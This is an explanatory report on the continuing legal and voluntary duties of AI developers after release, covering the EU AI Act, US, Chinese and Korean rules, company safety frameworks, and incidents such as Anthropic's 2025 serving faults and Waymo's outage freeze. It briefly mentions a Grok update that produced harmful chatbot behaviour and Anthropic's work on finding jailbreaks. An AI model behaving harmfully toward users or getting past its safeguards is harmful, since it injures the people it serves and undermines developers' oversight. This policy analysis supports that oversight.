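# The Continuing Duties of Developers to Keep Deployed AI Systems Robust, Reliable and Controllable

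## What developers owe after an AI system is released, and why

After releasing an AI system, a developer has continuing duties to monitor how it behaves in use, repair it, keep its protections against misuse working, and ensure that people can still correct or stop it. These duties exist because a system that passes its tests at release can still fail later. Some are legal requirements, notably under the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI. Others come from voluntary codes such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, companies' own published policies, and statements of principle that several bodies issued in 2019.

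In August 2025, some users of Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that the US company Anthropic had tested and released earlier that year, began getting worse responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was faults in the infrastructure that delivers the model to users. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, were not involved. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August. Software deployments in the last week of the month introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation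 only late in the month because the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback and its own evaluations did not detect the decline.

A release test examines one configuration at one time. The deployed system includes servers, compilers, instructions and tools as well as the model, and any of these can change. The conditions in which it is used can also change while the system stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained,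 and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, and the model may have been right more often than the nurses thought, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Even so, staff had to handle more alerts than they had planned for.

### Four properties

Documents on this subject repeatedly use four terms. *Maturity* is how thoroughly the people responsible for a system have found and removed its faults through testing and use. *Robustness* is how well the system keeps working under unusual inputs, changed conditions and deliberate attack. *Reliability* is how consistently it does what it is meant to do over time, under its stated conditions of use. *Controllability* is how well the people responsible can direct, correct, restrict and stop it in time to make a difference.

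Maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability tend to go together in practice, so examples that separate them are slightly artificial. A dictation program with ten years of corrections is mature, but it may still transcribe the same recording differently from one day to the next, fail on an accent its makers never collected, and run on offline devices that nobody can update or recall. A new vision system for drones might be robust, because fog, glare and doctored signs hardly lower its performance, yet still miss one object in five in any weather, have mostly undiscovered faults, and give operators no way to intervene in flight. A machine that sorts parcels under one lamp in one warehouse can be reliable for months even though nobody has looked for its faults, a new bulb would make it fail, and the staff cannot override its choices. A laboratory prototype that waits for a person's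 approval before each step and halts at a keystroke is controllable even if it is full of bugs, behaves erratically, and fails on unusual inputs.

The meaning of "reliability" varies between documents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it as an umbrella term for consistency between runs, robustness, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the consequences of failure are). The paper's main warning is that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. This holds whichever meaning is used, so a developer has to measure capability and reliability separately.

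A measure that strengthens one property can weaken another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests piled up and late replies added to the congestion. A press report, Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025), described cars freezing mid-ride across the city. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution in its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. At this scale, the control measure made the service less robust. Waymo kept better control over the fleet as a whole, since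 it could pause the service and direct its cars to pull over. It has responded with an update that lets cars act "more decisively" in an outage, which gives up some of the original caution.

### Who is who

The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model or system. A *product company* builds on a model, often another firm's, by adding its own instructions, tools and interface. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the result in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital, and the *user* is the person who operates it. EU law also uses the term "provider" for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. In the sepsis case, Epic Systems is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the nurse is a user, while the patient, who bears most of the risk, has none of these roles.

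One organisation can both develop a model and sell a product built on it, and a failure may arise in only one of those roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the models used in Claude Code, the programming tool it sells. In the spring of 2026 three changes made the tool worse: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to these product changes and reports that the API other firms use to access the models was unaffected. A product company could make the same three mistakes with another developer's sound model, and that developer might never find out.

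### Where the wording comes from

The phrase that joins the four properties dates from 25 May 2019, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several research institutes endorsed the text the same day. Under the heading "Control Risks", the drafters wrote that "continuous efforts should be made" to improve all four properties in order to protect the data, the system itself and the environment in which the system operates. The sentence appears in the part on research and development, but protecting the operating environment makes sense as a purpose only for a system in use.

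Six days later China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of technology firms and universities with close ties to the industry ministry, published a draft Joint Pledge for comment. Under Article 5, in New America's *Translation* (2019), signatories would ensure that their systems operate safely, reliably and controllably "throughout their lifecycle", and would "continuously improve system maturity, robustness, and anti-tampering capabilities". They would also make sure that people could supervise a system and promptly take it over. On this wording, systems must be reliable and controllable at all times, while their maturity and robustness should keep improving.

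The division lasted less than a month. On 17 June a national expert committee issued its Governance Principles, which moved reliability and controllability to the list of things to "continuously improve", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The list also includes robustness, but maturity no longer appears.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019 and revised it on 3 May 2024. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Digital Policy Alert's comparison of the versions notes that the 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that misbehaves. Principle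 1.4 does not require systems to improve beyond what is needed to meet these standards. Principle 1.5 adds risk management "on an ongoing basis". The Recommendation is not legally binding on governments, but 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles by the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, its account of the revision.

### Maintaining a level and raising it

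These texts conflate two duties that require different work: maintaining a system at the level it had at release, and raising it above that level whether or not anything has got worse.

A developer whose system is already good enough still has work to do under a duty to maintain it. The developer must know how robust, reliable and controllable the system was at release, keep measuring, and reverse any decline caused by new users, new attacks or new infrastructure. If the measurements hold steady, it may leave the system alone. Under a duty to improve the system, it must keep looking for faults that nobody has reported and adopt better methods as they appear, even when the measurements are steady. Because this duty is "continuous", there is no point at which the developer has done enough.

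Many apparent improvements to AI systems are maintenance under harder conditions. A defence against a new kind of attack restores the protection that users had before the attack existed, and when Waymo revises a protocol to suit a larger fleet, it is catching up with its own growth. Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, four years after the first, is a clearer case of improvement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems over 227,091 hospital encounters. Its main measure was roughly the probability that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92.

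In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original version of its sepsis model and 95 using the new one. A duty to maintain requires Epic to keep the original from getting worse for those hospitals. A duty to raise also requires Epic to give them a practicable way to move to the new version. The hospitals would have to do some of the work, since all four sites in the study tuned the new model on their own past patients before switching it on. The original may never have been good enough. Several independent validations had found it poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis, so maintaining it would also preserve its faults.

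That is the best argument for a duty to raise, and it applies above all to maturity, because a developer that only maintains a system at its release level leaves in place every defect it had not yet found. The counterargument is that each improvement is also a change. One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 came from an attempt to improve how Claude selects its next word. The new code removed an old workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug. A developer under constant pressure to improve could easily end up with a less reliable system. It seems reasonable to ask every developer to maintain its system and remove serious faults once it learns of them, and to demand further improvement only where the remaining harm justifies the risk of another change.

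### What turns a principle into a duty

Nobody can hold a developer to either duty until four things are clear: the *holder*, the organisation that must act; the *standard*, the level that counts as enough; the *trigger or interval*, which fixes when the work falls due; and the *evidence*, a record from which an outsider can tell whether the holder did the work. An invented rule for the sepsis model could require the hospital to check, each month and whenever daily alerts rise by a quarter, what share of alerts were correct. If the share were below one in five, Epic would have to correct the model or advise the hospital to pause it. Both would have to keep the results for three years. People could dispute every number in this rule, but they could also check whether Epic and the hospital had complied.

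The Beijing sentence does not usably specify who must act, to what standard, how often, or with what evidence. "Efforts should be made" leaves out who should make them, although the item just above it in the same list does name "researchers and developers". "Improve" gives a direction but no level. "Continuous" sounds strict but sets no deadline, and the choice of interval matters a good deal. In July 2025 a faulty code update changed the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the developers' account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A monthly check, which might be ample for a slow change in hospital patients, would most likely have missed it. A neighbouring item recommends making systems more traceable and auditable but does not specify what to record. A developer that fixed one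 bug a year could claim to have complied, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

The other texts do somewhat better. The holders of the Joint Pledge's duties are its signatories, and Article 8 calls for clear responsibilities at each stage so that people can quickly identify the responsible party after a harm. The OECD text comes closest, with a trigger (a risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour), some evidence (traceable datasets, processes and decisions) and a loose standard (no "unreasonable" risk). But it assigns duties to "AI actors" according to their roles and their ability to act, which doesn't settle whether Epic or the hospital should have acted first.

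The technology news site TechNode wrote in 2019 that the Beijing principles lacked concrete steps for implementation and, like earlier principles from elsewhere, did too little to address the real development and use of AI. It still found more substance in them than in the OECD's text of that year. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019), who had read the Chinese original, suspected from its general language that the drafters had not put extensive effort into it.

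The text answers this criticism in an item headed "Subdivision and Implementation", which calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields and uses, and for implementation throughout a system's life cycle. The Joint Pledge likewise provides for later norms in each industry, and Article 11 commits its signatories to making principles such as controllability more measurable. This is a fair answer for a first statement in 2019, but it makes the value of the principles depend on what followed.

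Later documents supplied some of the detail. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, assigns measures to named groups such as research institutions, service providers and users. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its second version suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which are specific enough for an inspector to ask to see. Global Trade Alert compared the national rules that implement OECD principle 1.4 and found a patchwork in which even jurisdictions that impose the same kind of requirement differ on the details. A developer that sells in several countries therefore has to work out its duties in each one separately.

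## Working out which legal duties apply and who holds them

A company can work out its post-release legal duties in four steps. It classifies the system, finds the jurisdictions whose laws apply, identifies each organisation's role, and lists each role's duties and when they take effect. Classification comes first because using a language model to filter job applicants creates many more duties than using the same model as a drafting aid.

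In a hypothetical example, Company A, in California, has trained a very large general-purpose language model and sells access to it over the internet. Company B, in Dublin, has used the model to build a product that reads CVs and scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter. Employer C, a Belgian supermarket chain, uses B's product to decide whom to interview. The three firms are independent of one another.

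### Classifying the system

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model is not an AI system by itself, but becomes part of one when a company adds components such as a user interface. A's model therefore falls under the chapter on general-purpose models, and B's product falls under the rules for systems.

A system can be high-risk by two routes. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which include marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside assessment before sale, as it does for many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the product route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency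 or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*, 2026).

B's product is high-risk because it is used in hiring. Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. A tool that only copied CVs into a standard form might be exempt, but B's product profiles applicants by evaluating them on their personal history, so it is not exempt.

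Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to a higher category, models with systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training A's model took more than 10^26, which also brings it within the American state laws.

### Finding the jurisdictions

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and to any deployer in the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, an agency in London that ran B's product and sent the rankings to C in Brussels would be covered.

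California's and New York's frontier-model laws apply according to the size of the developer and its model, so they cover A but not B or C. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. South Korea's statute extends to conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. If C opened shops in Seoul and hired through B's product there, B would also have to comply with Korean law.

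### Identifying the roles

Under the AI Act, A is the provider of a general-purpose model. B is the provider of a high-risk system because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. C is the deployer. The applicant has no role, like the patient in the sepsis case, but C must give applicants some information.

These roles can change after release. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three cases. The first is putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The second is making a substantial modification, roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or purpose. The third is giving a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it so.

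C could become a provider without writing any code. Suppose it cancels B's product and a manager uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead. C has then given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it takes on the provider's duties of risk management, documentation, assessment and monitoring. A human resources department could easily miss this if it thinks it has only bought a subscription.

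When a new provider takes over in this way, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. C may therefore get no help if the chatbot's terms of use clearly prohibit such a change.

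B's relation to A is different because B built a new system out of A's model rather than taking over a finished one. Article 25(4) requires B and A to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that B needs to comply with the Act. The amended paragraph explicitly names AI models, and its exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A new entry in the list of penalties allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that neglect the agreement, with a more lenient rule for smaller firms.

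B would also take on the duties of a model provider if it modified A's model heavily enough. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Adapting a very large model to recruitment vocabulary will use far less than that.

### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

B's duties start with risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires B to plan and run it as a continuous process throughout the product's lifecycle, and to review it regularly and systematically. B must identify known and foreseeable risks, reassess them based on what it learns from the product in use, and take suitable measures against them.

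The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. B must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how B measures this, so that C and any inspector can hold B to the declared figure. If B declares that its product agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 85% of applicants, a later figure of 74% is a problem even if nobody has complained.

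"Consistently" suggests maintaining a level rather than raising it, but recital 74, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces, ties the appropriate level to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes over time. The more natural reading is that B must meet the state of the art when it puts the product on the market and then maintain its declared level. One could instead argue that 85% is appropriate in 2028 but too low in 2032, when better methods are common. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. However, the review under Article 9 makes it hard for B to ignore a cheap, well-known remedy for a risk it has found, so the Act does contain a modest duty to improve.

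The European Commission's *Article 72* requires B to have a documented post-market monitoring system, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the product's lifetime, so B cannot just wait for complaints. The data must let B judge whether the product still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management and accuracy. Where relevant, B must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems, such as one that applicants use to write their CVs.

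C's duties are narrower but immediate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor the system's operation. C must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses the system in the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If C has reason to think that using the product as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform B and the authority without undue delay and suspend use.

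These articles clearly name the holder and require written evidence, which are two of the four things that make a duty enforceable. The third, the standard, is partly B's own declaration. The fourth, the interval, is the weak point, because "regular" review and "systematic" collection could mean daily or yearly. The Commission was to specify the contents of monitoring plans in a binding act by February 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that, under the amendments, the Commission will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, while providers must still have a monitoring system and plan. The amending regulation's recitals describe the template as voluntary and the change as giving providers flexibility. This makes it harder for an inspector to call any particular plan inadequate.

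### When the duties start

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Older guides can be checked against the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which lists the new dates.

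The monitoring duty in Article 72 seems to have nothing to apply to yet, although on a literal reading it is already in force. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9, 15, 25 and 26. It does not cover Chapter IX, which contains Article 72 and has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 72 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those the EU has postponed. B would still be wise to start monitoring before those rules apply, because it will need a record of normal performance for comparison and cannot collect one in retrospect.

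Some duties already apply. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable way. If B added a chatbot to interview applicants, B could not wait until December 2027 to have it identify itself as AI.

Product law complicates the duties for other systems. A provider of medical software may make its AI monitoring part of the monitoring that medical-device law already requires, if the protection is equivalent. The Commission may also limit, by 2 August 2027, some AI Act duties for products whose own legislation protects people at least as well. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 72. AI in machinery moves largely to the machinery rules, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements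 to those rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems released before these dates. Under the amended text, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to their operators only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the relevant date on. The ban on prohibited practices applies regardless. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed.

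Recital 39 of the amending regulation attaches the exemption to the "type and model" of a system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same design without new certification. The term "operators" includes deployers, so the exemption would remove C's duties under Article 26 as well as B's duties. If B launched its product in November 2027 and a competitor launched an identical one in January 2028, only the competitor and its customers would have to comply. B could still be signing up private employers under the exemption in 2032. The recital doesn't define a "unit" of software that runs on the provider's own servers.

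Critics object to the lack of an end date. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026* (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole". This is a secondary account, and the date it gives for public authorities, 31 December 2030, differs from the one in the adopted law. His point still holds for private buyers, and the delay gave companies sixteen more months to put hiring systems on the market under the old rules.

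A related argument is that the exemption discourages improvement. Suppose B could redesign its product so that it wrongly rejects a quarter fewer applicants. The redesign would cost €200,000, and B would then have to spend another €400,000 to comply with the Act. B pays neither if it leaves the product alone. The Act therefore triples the cost of improving the product, and the provider with the worst old system has the most to lose by replacing it.

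Several things weaken the effect. Only significant design changes end the exemption, so B can still fix bugs. Recital 177 of the original Act treats such changes as equivalent in substance to substantial modifications, so updates that the provider planned for may not end the exemption. Large employers may insist on a compliant product. Data protection and discrimination law also apply to old systems, and the EU's new product liability rules give their makers a further reason to repair dangerous defects.

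Products built on hosted models are also hard to keep unchanged. A will eventually retire the model B's product depends on, and B will then have to move to another. Article 111(2) does not specify who must make the significant change for the exemption to end. If A replaced the model and the new one altered how B's product evaluates people, B might lose its exemption because of a decision it had no part in.

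So the argument is right about the direction of the incentive, and it is strongest for self-contained software that a company sells to private buyers and can leave untouched for a decade. Nobody can yet measure the size of the effect, because the cut-off is more than a year away. Legislators could have set a fixed deadline instead, as they did in Article 111(3), which requires providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 to comply by 2 August 2027 whether or not the models change. A fixed deadline gives companies time to adapt old systems without encouraging them to leave those systems unchanged.

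### Models with systemic risk

All providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep their technical documentation up to date, as well as the information they make available to companies that build on their models. That information must give those companies a good understanding of what the models can and cannot do.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. A must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those arising from the model's use. It must track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Because these duties cover use and incidents, they continue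 after release. The article sets no intervals for this work, and A may show compliance through the Code of Practice, which is more specific.

The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to comply or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

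The amendments also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, exclusive competence to supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If A launched its own CV-screening product, the AI Office would supervise it and could inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties. National authorities still supervise B's product, because it is built on another firm's model. After a failure in the example, A would answer to the Commission for its model, while B and C would answer to national regulators, and each regulator would start with a different part of the evidence.

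Article 55 gives C's applicants little protection because it addresses systemic risk, which means large-scale harm stemming from the abilities of the most advanced models. A modest decline in how well a system ranks supermarket applicants would hardly qualify, though a hidden bias across thousands of products built on the same model might.

### The United States, China and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. They must issue a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified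 model. They must also report critical safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since its 2026 amendments, it closely follows the Californian model. Developers must publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

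Both laws address catastrophic risks. California's threshold is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Neither law requires A to keep its model reliable at ordinary work, to repair it, or to warn B before changing it. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise it makes there about monitoring or safeguards can become legally binding.

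China regulates the everyday service more directly. Its binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 13 requires providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict their functions, or suspend or end their access. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain the model. The final text dropped this deadline, which made the correction duty more realistic but harder to check. That duty covers only illegal content, so a poor but lawful ranking of CVs would not trigger it.

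The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by lacking the circuit breakers it suggests. This version adds preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. Its predecessor from TC260 already recommended that developers track and promptly repair software and hardware flaws, and warned that security flaws in a foundation model pass to models built on it. A regulator may well treat such advice as a sign of what it expects under the binding rules, but a compliance list should separate the guidance from those rules.

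South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, must have plans for managing risks and protecting users, and must provide for human supervision. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. These duties are binding, but the fines are small and the government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing them.

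### When A changes the model

Suppose that B launched its product in January 2028, so that all the EU duties apply. In March, A replaces the model with a cheaper version but keeps the same product name. The new version gives more weight to gaps in employment, so parents returning to work rank lower. C always interviews the top 30% of applicants, so the number of interviews stays the same and C notices nothing. B checks the product's accuracy every quarter and finds the decline in June, after C has rejected several thousand people.

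| Duty | A, model provider | B, product provider | C, employer | The gap after A's silent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | Systemic risks of the model (Article 55); nothing specific to hiring | The product's performance and compliance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) | The product's operation, following B's instructions (Article 26) | B compares results with a baseline for a model that A no longer runs; C watches for the faults that B's old instructions describe |
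| **Correct** | Faults that create systemic risk; other help as the written agreement provides (Articles 55 and 25) | Any failure of the product to comply (Article 20) | Input data under its own control (Article 26) | Only A can restore the old model; B can adjust its product or change supplier |
| **Inform** | Keeps documentation current for companies that build on the model (Article 53); gives B the information in their agreement (Article 25) | Tells C about accuracy and limitations; reports serious incidents to the authorities | Tells B and the authorities about risks; tells workers and applicants about the system | The Act sets no period of notice to B, and neither B nor C can pass on what it does not know |
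| **Stop** | Restricts or withdraws the model if the Commission requires it | Disables, withdraws or recalls a product that does not comply (Article 20) | Suspends use when it has reason to suspect a risk (Article 26) | C can stop at once but is likely to learn last |

B holds most of the duties even though it had the least control over what went wrong. A's documentation duty under Article 53 helps B only partly, because A can satisfy it by updating a web page that B doesn't think to read. California law would require a transparency report only if the new version counted as substantially modified.

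Article 25(4) gives B its best claim to advance notice. B cannot keep its product's performance consistent if the main component changes without warning, so notice of changes is arguably part of the "necessary information" that the agreement must specify. But the Act leaves the details to the two firms, and B may be one of A's hundred thousand customers, on standard terms and with no one to negotiate with. The AI Office can recommend model contract terms, but the sentence granting that power lists tools, services, components and processes, not AI models, even though the 2026 amendments added models to the duty itself.

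B could argue, more boldly, that A itself becomes a provider. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market, and A has arguably done that to B's product by changing the model. A would answer that it changed its own model, not B's product, and may not even know that B uses the model for hiring. A's reading seems better, so B should not rely on this argument.

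*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises this division of labour more generally. It accepts that one company should carry the main responsibility before release, to avoid duplicate work. But it argues that rigid roles are counterproductive after release, when harms are harder to foresee and responsibility is more diffuse, and proposes "accountability across the value chain", with more cooperation and information sharing.

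The diagnosis fits the example well. The remedy is risky because if every company shares a duty, each can leave it to the others, and the applicant needs someone to complain to. It would be better to keep B responsible for the product and give it a firm right to the information it needs from A.

Until the law provides that right, B has to get it by contract. B should ask A for a version of the model that does not change under the same name, a stated number of days' notice before any replacement, and a period in which both versions run so that B can compare them on real CVs. It also needs a named contact at A who can restore the old version. If A refuses, B can run the same test CVs through the model every night and look for changes in the ranking. This costs little, and in March it would probably have caught the change by Tuesday morning. C should require B to tell it about any change of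 model, and should check who is getting interviews as well as how many.

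## Reading what developers have promised in codes and safety frameworks

The Code of Practice and companies' safety frameworks supply the dates that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves out. The Code does this for the companies that have signed it (its signatories), while safety frameworks are companies' own published policies on severe risks. Both mix firm promises with descriptions, hopes and options the company keeps open, often within one paragraph. The exact wording matters because a law such as California's can make it binding.

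### Taking a promise apart

A reader can identify a continuing duty by looking for the verb, what triggers the work, how often it recurs, the exceptions, and who in the company is responsible for it.

How firmly a promise binds a developer usually depends mostly on its verb. Under the Code, signatories "will" assess risk continuously, partly through lighter evaluations at set trigger points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a similar sentence, except that the company "may from time to time" conduct such evaluations. OpenAI could run none for a year and still comply with that sentence. Verbs such as "aim", "expect" and "work toward" fall between the two. They commit a company to an effort at most, and outsiders can rarely show that the effort was too small.

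Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a much clearer promise: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The wording is firm, the schedule depends on the calendar, and no exception follows. If more than six months pass without a new report, anyone can tell that Anthropic is late. A later passage requires the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each report.

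Firm wording can still mislead if the document containing it has a weaker status. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was that the company "will establish" an internal method for finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them. The policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", although this one reads like a promise. Anthropic reported that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, and it took the goal off the Roadmap thirteen days later. A company can complete a goal like this one, but a duty to keep its testing at that level would continue indefinitely.

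Anyone who relies on a framework should keep a dated copy, because the developer may have changed the promise by the time a dispute arises. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) records that in 2024 the company found it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026.

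### What the Code requires after release

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk continuously after release by running lighter evaluations such as automated tests, conducting post-market monitoring and taking account of serious incidents. If the results give cause for concern, the signatory must investigate further. It must also carry out a full assessment before release and again when certain later events occur, identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

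Signatories choose their own trigger points for the lighter evaluations, such as a date, an amount of computing power, a wider group of users or a new tool. Each signatory's framework must describe and justify the choice, so an inspector should look there first. If the framework lists only "major releases", the signatory has promised much less than the word "continuously" suggests.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess the framework itself every 12 months after it puts the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has become materially inadequate. The assessment must cover any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and include a plan if further departures are likely. This record would be valuable to an outsider, but the notification rule in Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework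 and its updates and does not mention the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring. It lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and watching public forums for patterns of use. A signatory must take the list into account but need not adopt any particular method. The signatory must gather information about what the model can do and tends to do, what tools and access it has, and what effects it produces. If the signatory sells its own products built on the model, it must also monitor the model inside them.

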